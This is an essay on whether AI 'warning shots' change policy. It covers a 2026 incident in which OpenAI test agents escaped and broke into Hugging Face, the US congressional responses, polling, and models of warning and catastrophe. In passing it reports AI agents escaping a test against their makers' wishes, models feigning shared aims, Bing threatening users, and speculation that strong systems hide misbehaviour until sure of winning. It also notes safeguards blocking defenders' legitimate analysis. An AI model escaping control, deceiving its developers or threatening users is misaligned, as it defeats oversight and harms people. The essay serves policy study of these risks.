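| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | None directly |
| 10 November | American AI Security Act introduced | Proposal |
| 16 November | Commerce Department rule on access to restricted chips | Binding rule |
| 19 November | House caucus launched; FRONTIER Act rewrite outlined | Proposals |

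### The elections and the new caucus

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate on 3 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January 2027 they will decide which bills Congress considers and which witnesses it hears. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them (National Law Review), but such a request does not bind the companies.

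On 19 November Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its plans include drafting legislation, connecting members' offices with outside experts, and calling in developers, specialists and officials after serious incidents (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). Besides the three founders, the caucus began with 26 members. Seven were Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. A caucus can't pass laws itself, but it gives experts a regular way into Congress that could outlast the interest in any one incident, as the AI institutes outlasted the alarm of 2023.

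The same day, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covered, which would have limited safety advocates' freedom to strengthen the laws they had won in three states. Under the new outline, federal rules would be a minimum, and stricter state laws would survive. Industry had wanted the opposite, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the rewrite as one of several setbacks for the industry's campaign. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

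Two other representatives, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, had introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for up to 60 days before release and generally to follow the agency's recommendations.

Trump can still veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Passing a bill normally takes 60 votes in the Senate because of the filibuster. Democrats also disagree with one another about how to regulate AI, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take over part of their work.

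### What experts had gained by December

Attention is the easiest of the four signs to judge. Republican attorneys general, both parties in the House and an incoming majority all took up the subject within five months, and many of them described the danger much as AI safety specialists do. The caucus announcement, for instance, refers to "loss of control over advanced systems".

Access improved less than this suggests. METR and Redwood saw evidence that outsiders rarely see, and the new caucus promises briefings with technical experts. But only company heads signed the accord with Trump, and when the leaders of the House and the White House wanted advice on the problem in September, they summoned AI executives. After an accident, officials often avoid specialists who share the blame, but the companies whose systems had misbehaved kept the best access, probably because nobody else could do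 what the government was asking for.

| Sign of influence | Federal law on AI safety | Voluntary promise or step | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | None | OpenAI's cooperation with METR and Redwood; briefings for the caucus | Special committee on AI |
| Adoption of proposals | None | Internal and external auditors under the White House accord | Compulsory audits and incident reports |
| Delegated powers | None | None | Orders to shut down or suspend a model; government review before release |

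The accord counts as partial adoption of the outside audits that experts had wanted since at least SB 1047, but companies can stop complying at any time. Illinois had already required audits in a law that its governor signed before anyone knew of the breach. The state laws of 2025 and early 2026 therefore still bound AI developers more tightly in December than anything Washington had done in response to the incident.

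It's early to call this a failure. California's first chatbot law came 20 months after the death that prompted it. Congress did pass the 1962 drug law within about three months of the thalidomide news, but Kefauver had a long-debated bill and, by the end, a president who supported it. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had a month-old draft and a president who opposed binding rules.

The breach counts against the harm version of the claim on attention, because a near miss got the attention of more officials than the theft of hundreds of millions of records did. The evidence on the last two signs fits neither of the strong versions, because the event happened and the officials listened, but experts had gained no federal powers by December.

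### Public opinion before and after

The AP-NORC Center surveyed American adults in September, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported the results on 8 October. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Roughly three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the pace was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In an October survey cited by the National Law Review, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation.

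The public was also worried before July. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to about half in 2023 and stayed there through 2025. Because the questions differ, comparing the results would not isolate the effect of the breach. But support for rules was already so broad that the breach could not have added much to it.

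The incidents may have changed how much AI mattered to voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Because the poll combined the two, someone angry about the electricity a data centre uses would give the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI. The concern also did not clearly favour either party. Smalley cites midterm polling in which 43 percent trusted neither party to manage AI.

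### Other explanations for the change

Opposition to data centres is one rival explanation. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, and some successful candidates campaigned mainly against local projects. These voters helped to elect a Congress more willing to regulate AI, but they were mostly objecting to visible local harms. Their complaints don't explain why representatives introduced a kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI's admission, or why ten members wrote to their leaders about escaped models.

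The effect of the labs' own warnings is harder to separate from that of the breach. By the autumn, several company leaders were calling for slower progress so that regulation could catch up. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes lawmakers' concern in mid-September to such warnings from industry. The two July bills and the August letters came before Coxon's accusations and most of the executives' appeals, so the breach probably did more to prompt them. The September wave had several causes. Beyer cited both recent cyberattacks involving AI agents and the growing warnings from people at AI companies as reasons for joining the caucus.

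In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin judges that the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Wiblin hosts a podcast for people concerned about AI risks and wants strong regulation. He offers no measurement, but the timing is consistent with his view. If he is right, some of that support came from an expert drawing attention by resigning, which an expert can do before any accident happens.

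Faster progress in AI is a third candidate. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of cyberattacks involving AI, counts 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI did attack work itself, rather than only assisting a person, in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. Reporters and security firms were also looking harder for such cases after July, which may explain some of the increase. In early December the AI search company Perplexity said it had blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to steal its cloud credentials. Related attacks had succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

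Progress and the breach are compatible explanations, since more capable models made an incident like the one in July more likely. If OpenAI's test had gone to plan, another company's agents might well have given Congress a similar reason to act a few months later. Anthropic's cases had already happened, and they came to light because the OpenAI incident prompted Anthropic to look for them.

### People who drew the opposite lesson

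On 14 September, after the summer's incidents, President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the next day that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. He feared that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Sputnik in 1957 and DeepSeek's release in 2025 had already strengthened the same argument, and the July breach did not weaken it for people who thought the real danger was a rival with better AI.

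Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted industry to design the rules first and Congress to put some of them into law later.

Some people in the industry took the breach as a reason to get powerful models to defenders sooner. Altman was in Washington that week to argue for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. Security specialists told Axios that within months, freely available models would match what OpenAI's had done, so criminals would soon have the same abilities. An official who believes this could reasonably conclude that slowing American companies would leave hospitals and utilities less protected.

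Hugging Face's experience gives that argument some support. When its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with Claude models, the safeguards, which could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker improving one, blocked them. The staff used an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead. Hugging Face said explicitly that it was not arguing against safeguards, and OpenAI later gave it special access to its models. Even so, the episode gave supporters of open models a good example, and experts who call for stricter safeguards now have to explain how defenders would get around them.

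The disagreement is a framing contest of the kind that Boin, 't Hart and McConnell describe. Both sides accept that agents broke into Hugging Face. They disagree about whether the break-in was a fault in one company's testing, a sign that AI systems are becoming uncontrollable, or a preview of what hostile governments and criminals will do. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards for the test, so a sceptic can say the public was never exposed to a model in that state.

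### The scandal at Nvidia

The federal AI bill that had come closest to passing by early December concerned chip exports to China, and its momentum came mostly from an event other than the agent incidents. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at a large customer of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang admitted to an affair and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly.

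Critics in both parties were already unhappy with how the administration had policed chip sales. The scandal led them to push for export restrictions in the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily veto. Lau and colleagues list four existing bills that supplied language for the restrictions. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and block Chinese companies from using them remotely. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against one form of remote use, Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Unlike the measures that followed the Hugging Face breach, the rule was binding.

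Kingdon's framework explains this better than a theory based on harm. The chip bills were ready and both parties already saw China as a threat, so a scandal involving a suspected spy was enough to move the bills forward. Supporters of AI safety rules have tried to use the scandal too. After Huang testified on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that his conduct showed why Congress could not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

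Many AI safety specialists support export controls, and Wiblin thinks stricter ones would help the United States negotiate a treaty with China. But the controls limit who can buy chips, so they would not stop an American company's agents from escaping a test. Speaker Johnson, who had said in September that AI companies could police themselves, supported adding the chip restrictions to the defence bill.

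## How likely a warning shot that changes AI policy is

As the Hugging Face breach showed, an event can alarm officials without producing a binding rule. Anyone who hopes that a warning shot will change AI policy is therefore hoping for more than an event. Five things have to happen:

1. AI plays a part in an alarming event short of catastrophe.
2. The event comes while governments can still prevent the catastrophe.
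3. Officials and the public notice it.
4. They blame AI for it, and not only a criminal or a careless company.
5. Governments respond by restraining AI development.

A warning shot changes policy only if several steps all happen, so the overall chance can be low even if no single step looks very unlikely. If people notice 80 percent of alarming events and blame AI for 60 percent of those, and governments respond with restraint to 25 percent of the events blamed on AI, then about one alarming event in eight leads to restraint (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.12). These figures are illustrative, and the 25 percent is probably too high, given the record in other fields.

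If each event independently had a 12 percent chance of leading to restraint, the chance that at least one of five did so would be about 47 percent. The true figure could be lower, because the same politicians would be responding each time and a government that had ignored four events might well ignore the fifth. But pressure from recent events can also add up, as in the threshold model, which could make the figure higher.

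### Eight criteria for a warning that works

A 2026 essay by writers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development examines the chain in more detail. It is the same essay that counts a warning shot as effective only if it turns people against AI. The writers set eight criteria and graded several kinds of event on the first seven as a pass, a fail or uncertain. They did not grade the eighth, whether a proposal is ready, because it depends little on the event itself. The table summarizes their reasoning.

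| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | Military use of AI | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible on present knowledge | Plausible | Partly under way | Probable |
| Timely | Prevention is still possible | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Yes | Robots yes, command systems hardly | Yes |
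| Sudden | People share a single moment of shock | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | The event contradicts what people believed | Yes | Doubtful | Only if very severe |
| Attributed | People see AI as a cause | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably |
| Backlash | People turn against further development | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely at first |
| Response available | A legitimate proposal has well-placed advocates | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

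A pandemic would shock everyone, but people might never learn that AI had helped cause it. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and finding out whether the maker of a virus had consulted a chatbot would be even harder. An AI company could search its records, but it may have kept only the conversations its filters flagged, and filters that failed to stop the misuse may also have failed to flag it. A careful attacker could divide the work among several accounts or run an open model privately. Scientists would probably also use AI to develop treatments, which would give companies an argument for building more of it. The pandemic could also absorb governments' attention without slowing AI development much.

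Military uses of AI arrive gradually and partly in secret. The US military began developing its Maven Smart System, which uses AI to find targets, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, and most of the world treated robotic assaults as news for the defence industry. Ukraine's General Staff says such machines reduce casualties by up to 30 percent, so people who see them at work may want their own army to buy some. Footage of armed robots suppressing a crowd in a wealthy democracy might cause more anger, but people might blame the police and the manufacturer.

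Two earlier cyberattacks suggest that disruption to daily life does more than technical sophistication to make an attack on infrastructure memorable. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but this impressed few people outside the security world. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution and drivers queued for petrol. Attackers now use AI so routinely that people would probably blame it for part of the next such attack. But AI companies can answer that defenders need the same abilities, as Anthropic did after the espionage campaign of 2025.

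The writers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. But they want a halt, a high standard that an event leading only to compulsory audits would not meet. The criteria are also hard to meet together, because if experts consider an event likely, some of the audience already expects it. The essay leaves fully autonomous rogue systems for later work, although a loss-of-control incident may be the kind of event that people most readily blame on AI, as they did in July 2026.

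### The case for expecting small events first

A more hopeful argument starts from the sizes of accidents. In many fields, small accidents are far more common than large ones, and the numbers roughly follow a power law. This means that the number of events of size x or more is proportional to x^(−a), where the exponent a measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Events of size s or more then outnumber events of a larger size S or more by

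(S/s)^a.

Earthquakes follow such a law closely. Those of magnitude 5 or more are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 6 or more.

If a = 0.5 and S is a million times s, the ratio is 1,000,000^0.5, or 1,000 to 1. Killing everyone would mean roughly eight billion deaths, and a millionth of that is 8,000. On these numbers, we should expect about a thousand AI accidents that kill at least 8,000 people for each one that kills everyone. If the sizes come in random order, the first of these accidents has a one in a thousand chance of being the one that kills everyone.

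The answer depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody knows for AI.

| Exponent a | Events of size s or more for each of size S or more | Chance that the first is of size S or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 25 percent |
| 0.2 | 16 | 6 percent |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 percent |

Even with a favourable exponent of a = 0.5, an event a million times as large is only a thousand times as rare, so the largest events still account for most of the expected harm. Smaller events are useful only if people learn from them.

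### Accidents and catastrophes may have different causes

The power-law argument assumes that the same process produces small and large events. Small and large earthquakes both come from slipping faults, so a record of small ones helps in estimating how often to expect large ones. But a complete record of accidents at nuclear power plants would not help in estimating how often to expect a nuclear war, because the two have different causes.

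Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs an AI research institute with him, think AI resembles the nuclear case. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Weak systems have clumsy accidents that people can survive. In their view, a system strong enough to defeat humanity would not make a mistake that lets people shut it down at the last moment. It might also behave well until it was sure of winning, in which case the most dangerous systems would have the best safety records.

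If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, any survivable disaster will come from a weak system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Companies could reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build better defences, or that the terrorist tricked the model only because it was too stupid, so the remedy is a smarter one. National security officials might draw a similar lesson. They are more likely to react to a new weapon or a sudden jump in military power than to a model that deceives its makers, and their remedies would address weapons.

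Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers could learn much from an accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes to particular wires, a leaking coolant line and the pure oxygen in the cabin, and redesigned the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until it misbehaves less often, without finding out the cause.

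Harm might also build up without any event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which the danger grows gradually. Accident statistics would not reveal this danger, and it would not meet Birkland's requirement of suddenness.

Other researchers expect many intermediate failures. Long before any AI system could overpower humanity, systems doing ordinary jobs might embezzle money or threaten their users and then hide it. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the EA Forum, cites cases that have already occurred, such as models that pretended to share their developers' aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also acted against their makers' wishes, though they were far from able to cause a global catastrophe. So it is no longer plausible that weak systems will show no signs of trouble, but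 the signs may become rarer as systems become more capable.

### The dispute over a fire alarm

An event also has to make people feel able to act. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. When two of the three were actors pretending not to care, the student reacted only 10 percent of the time.

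Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look frightened, so each one stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But it gets people to leave because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as a clear alarm about AI, because people could dispute every sign of danger. When a computer won at chess in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. Even leading inventors misjudge how close they are to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At one conference, after a panel of prominent researchers had agreed that human-level AI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive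 thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and the person sitting among actors didn't leave. In another test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. When fire broke out in a Woolworths store in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, and some diners had reportedly not wanted to leave their meals.

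Grace argued that if people rarely get a clear alarm, they must usually escape danger in some other way. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. She agreed that fear of looking foolish slows this process, and admitted that the process might be too slow for AI. But she thought it could be improved, and denied that people are unable to act without an alarm.

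Yudkowsky and Grace disagree mainly about whether opinion can shift much before AI reaches human level. Events since 2017 support Grace's view that it can. Many of the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction would have been embarrassed to do so a few years earlier. The post-breach essay *Warning shots* reports, from more than 15 years of personal experience, that concern has grown steadily and very quickly since the start of 2026. Yudkowsky did allow that the signs might eventually become blatant enough for people to speak more freely, and he was right that experts would keep disagreeing about what each new sign meant. Public concern levelled off in Pew's surveys after 2023.

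Grace's process has no deadline, though. Opinion could keep moving in the right direction and still arrive too late.

### How people get used to warnings

Repeated small warnings may also lead people to ignore larger ones. In *The Lemoine Effect*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares name the problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. They argue that the first person to raise a concern about AI is always the most easily alarmed, and raises it too early. Others rightly dismiss it, given the technology of the time, but the subject then seems silly and is hard to raise again even when the technology has improved.

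The pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes a related problem in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*. A weak system that tries to deceive or threaten people will look incompetent, even endearing, like a small child who threatens to kill a parent. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Many people made jokes and songs about it, and Microsoft treated it as a fault to patch.

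People also draw opposite lessons from near misses. Some conclude that disaster was close, and others that the danger can't be great, since nothing happened. Gwern notes that people have used the Cold War's nuclear near misses in both ways. Accident investigators call the second habit the normalisation of deviance. Staff break a rule or see a fault, nothing bad follows, and they come to regard the violation or fault as normal. After an accident, investigators find many earlier warnings that people had come to accept.

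This can happen even if events get steadily worse. If each incident is one and a half times as serious as the one before, and people compare it only with the last, every incident looks like a modest step, although the tenth is about 38 times as serious as the first. An incident ten times as serious as the last would stand out. These numbers are also illustrative, but they suggest that a jump in severity matters more than the total increase.

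People won't necessarily get used to AI incidents. The Hugging Face breach was a step up from the Mythos escape because it had an outside victim, and it drew much more attention. The next breach of the same type may get less attention unless it does more damage.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, adds that people may not recognise a disaster as a warning about AI at the time. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive care equipment and decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has stopped following the story, and the industry may dispute the finding. Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do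 next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her. She had studied how computers might learn language, and within months of first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, she had left her job and started campaigning.

Her hospital example leaves out regulators, who can force hospitals to share records and have found common causes behind scattered deaths before. But regulators still have to persuade the public. *Warning shots*, an EA Forum essay, argues that this has become harder because political groups now get their news from different sources and have little shared understanding of the world. Its author once assumed that some event would make politicians take AI risk seriously. A group that distrusts AI companies could accept that AI caused an event while another group dismissed the story as propaganda.

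### Forecasts of how people would respond

Few researchers have asked experts directly how a warning would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one such study. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 22 people, a mix of AI experts and skilled general forecasters, who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The sceptics put the risk of catastrophe at about 0.1 percent.

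*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports that the sceptics expected to raise their estimate from 0.1 percent to only 0.25 percent after a series of escalating disasters with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. They expected to raise it to 1 percent if evaluators found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, even if the discovery harmed nobody. This is further evidence against the harm version of the claim, at least for people who follow the subject closely.

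The concerned participants said that disasters of this kind would instead lower their estimate of the risk, apparently because they expected society to respond. The sceptics may have expected the same response, which would help explain why their estimate barely changed. The essay calls this explanation doubtful, since even a ten-year pause would end.

Sceptics might still support regulation after a disaster, despite these small numbers. A 0.25 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 20 million expected deaths, which would justify strict rules for almost any other technology. The study measured beliefs about the risk among very few participants, before AI agents had broken into anything on their own. A small prediction market from around the time of ChatGPT's release gave a 7 percent chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the danger more seriously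 by 2028. Neither forecast estimates the chance that an event will happen and lead to a law.

Soares used COVID-19 as a test of whether a visible disaster changes policy. In early 2021 he advised people concerned about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. He reasoned that if governments could not agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, they would hardly agree to restrain AI. Only a few researchers wanted to continue the virus work, whereas a rich industry wants to keep building AI. He later judged that the effort had achieved almost nothing, and as of August 2025 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still described such research as continuing largely without restraint.

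His critics replied that governments can handle one problem badly and another well, and gave as examples the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, the search for asteroids and the American programme that helped secure Soviet weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. One critic who had worked on British policy during the pandemic had found officials easy to influence. Others pointed out that advisers gain seniority with time, and that campaigners usually expect major legislation to take six to ten years. The critics are right that one case proves little, but six to ten years is a long time if AI progresses quickly.

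The best argument for optimism is that after an incident, experts can ask officials to respond to failures that have already occurred instead of a possible future, as *Preparing for a warning shot* puts it. Governments find this much easier to justify. The members of Congress who wrote to House leaders in September 2026 argued this way, but their bills did not get a vote.

### A race between warnings and catastrophe

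A simple model adds timing to the estimate. Suppose warnings that governments heed occur at random at an average rate of w a year, and catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of c a year. After heeding a warning, governments need L years to put effective restraints in place. They respond in time if no catastrophe happens before the first heeded warning or during the L years after it.

With constant rates, the chance that the warning comes first is w/(w + c), just as someone waiting at a stop for either of two buses is more likely to see the more frequent one first. The chance that no catastrophe happens in the next L years is e^(−cL). Multiplying them gives the chance of responding in time:

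[w/(w + c)] × e^(−cL).

In this example, w = 0.2, or one heeded warning every five years on average, and L = 2, or two years for governments to act. If catastrophe arrives at a rate of c = 0.05, about once in twenty years, the chance that policy changes first is 0.8 × 0.905, or about 0.72. If c = 0.3, about once in three years, the chance is 0.4 × 0.549, or about 0.22. The table shows the chances if warnings are heeded twice as often or governments act twice as fast.

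| Inputs (illustrative) | c = 0.05 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2, L = 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| w = 0.4, L = 2 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| w = 0.2, L = 1 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| w = 0.4, L = 1 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

All the inputs are illustrative, and experts disagree about c by far more than this table allows. The sceptics in the 2023 study would put it close to zero, which would give governments plenty of time. The model also assumes that the two rates are constant and independent, that the response removes the danger completely, and that governments do nothing without a warning. The three state laws suggest that governments can act without a warning and that their response may not remove all the danger.

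The value of c should be the rate at which the world reaches the "point of no return", which is harder to observe than a disaster. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes this point from extinction itself: after it, nobody can prevent extinction, though people might carry on happily without knowing. A warning that comes after that point is useless. When asked what would change their mind, one researcher said an AI system taking control of a data centre, but according to the essay that would probably be too late.

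The rate w is the number of serious events per year multiplied by the share that governments heed. If that share is 12 percent, the earlier figure for noticing, blame and restraint together, w = 0.2 would require five serious events every three years. After 2026 that frequency no longer seems far-fetched, so the share heeded probably limits w more. If governments heeded only 3 percent, the same events would give w = 0.05, and the chance of responding in time would fall to 0.45 for the lower value of c and 0.08 for the higher one.

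Faster progress in AI would probably produce more accidents as well as more danger. The extra accidents would not fully offset the extra danger, because governments would still need time to respond. If both w and c doubled while L stayed at two years, the chance of responding in time would fall from 0.72 to 0.65 for the lower value of c and from 0.22 to 0.12 for the higher one.

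## What experts can do when the harm is too large to wait for

A government may not heed any warning until it is too late to act. That doesn't mean governments should act on every expert's fear, because experts are sometimes wrong, and guarding against a danger that doesn't exist still costs money and limits freedom.

### The case for waiting

Governments wait for evidence before acting on most dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts advised on, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to judge. Officials who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

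Some researchers would ask for more evidence for policies that are harder to undo. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that a risk should meet a high standard of proof before governments commit heavily. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) adds that policy should help produce evidence as well as use it, and treats disagreement among experts as a reason to speed up that work. *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests that officials could also help scientists reach a consensus, including on what nobody knows yet.

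Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from the many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI catastrophe has no such record or precise model, so forecasts are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a government should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, did so for that reason.

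*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes earlier overreactions. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and the executive later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly helped a crime. The second example is a poor argument for waiting, though, because the bill came after a disaster.

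Waiting also gives people time to learn. No one was ready for how fast the first computer worms spread, and teenagers could bring down major shopping and search sites. Companies responded with better patching, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier government help might have reduced the damage.

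They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and testing the computer security of hospitals and power grids. They hope people with very different views of AI could agree on early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour competition and releasing open models, but admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

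### The case against waiting

People could learn from computer worms because they survived the first ones. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that societies can't learn from experience with them. Uncertainty is a weaker reason because ordinary risks are uncertain too. The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people use up a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, notes that societies can overcome that kind of tragedy once experience has taught them to act together.

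The public often worries more than experts do about familiar, vivid dangers, but Wiener expects the reverse with rare catastrophes. He doesn't think every expert's alarm justifies action, though, because a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. Narayanan and Kapoor give a possible example. If governments let only a few companies develop powerful AI, many services would depend on the same models, and attackers could use a single flaw to attack all of them.

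*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that officials who wait for evidence will get a biased sample of it. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Researchers study what is easy to measure. Past success can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after nine successful flights.

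Casper and colleagues also point to a history of industries asking for more research to delay rules. They print three unattributed pleas for better evidence, which are hard to tell apart, and ask readers to guess the speakers. One came from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024, and one from a scientist arguing against action on climate change in 1990. They add that five of the 2024 article on evidence-based policy's 17 authors had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose. A note that several authors had unlisted affiliations was later added to the article.

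Such a history is a good reason to ask who gains from delay, but it doesn't show that the risk in question is real. The warnings about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all proved correct. Someone could also list warnings that proved wrong, starting with the hazards that biologists feared from recombinant DNA. Relying on famous warnings creates the same selection problem as relying on famous disasters.

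The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. For food companies, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine and partly met five. Britain and the United States each fully met only one, having a government AI institute.

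The two camps largely agree on process rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom convened after his veto, restates the evidence dilemma, and the law that followed consists mostly of process rules. Critics of such rules worry that they lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information the rules produced persuaded officials. But a law that requires little can instead relieve the pressure for a stronger one, since a government that makes companies publish documents can say it has dealt with the problem.

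### The choice as a calculation

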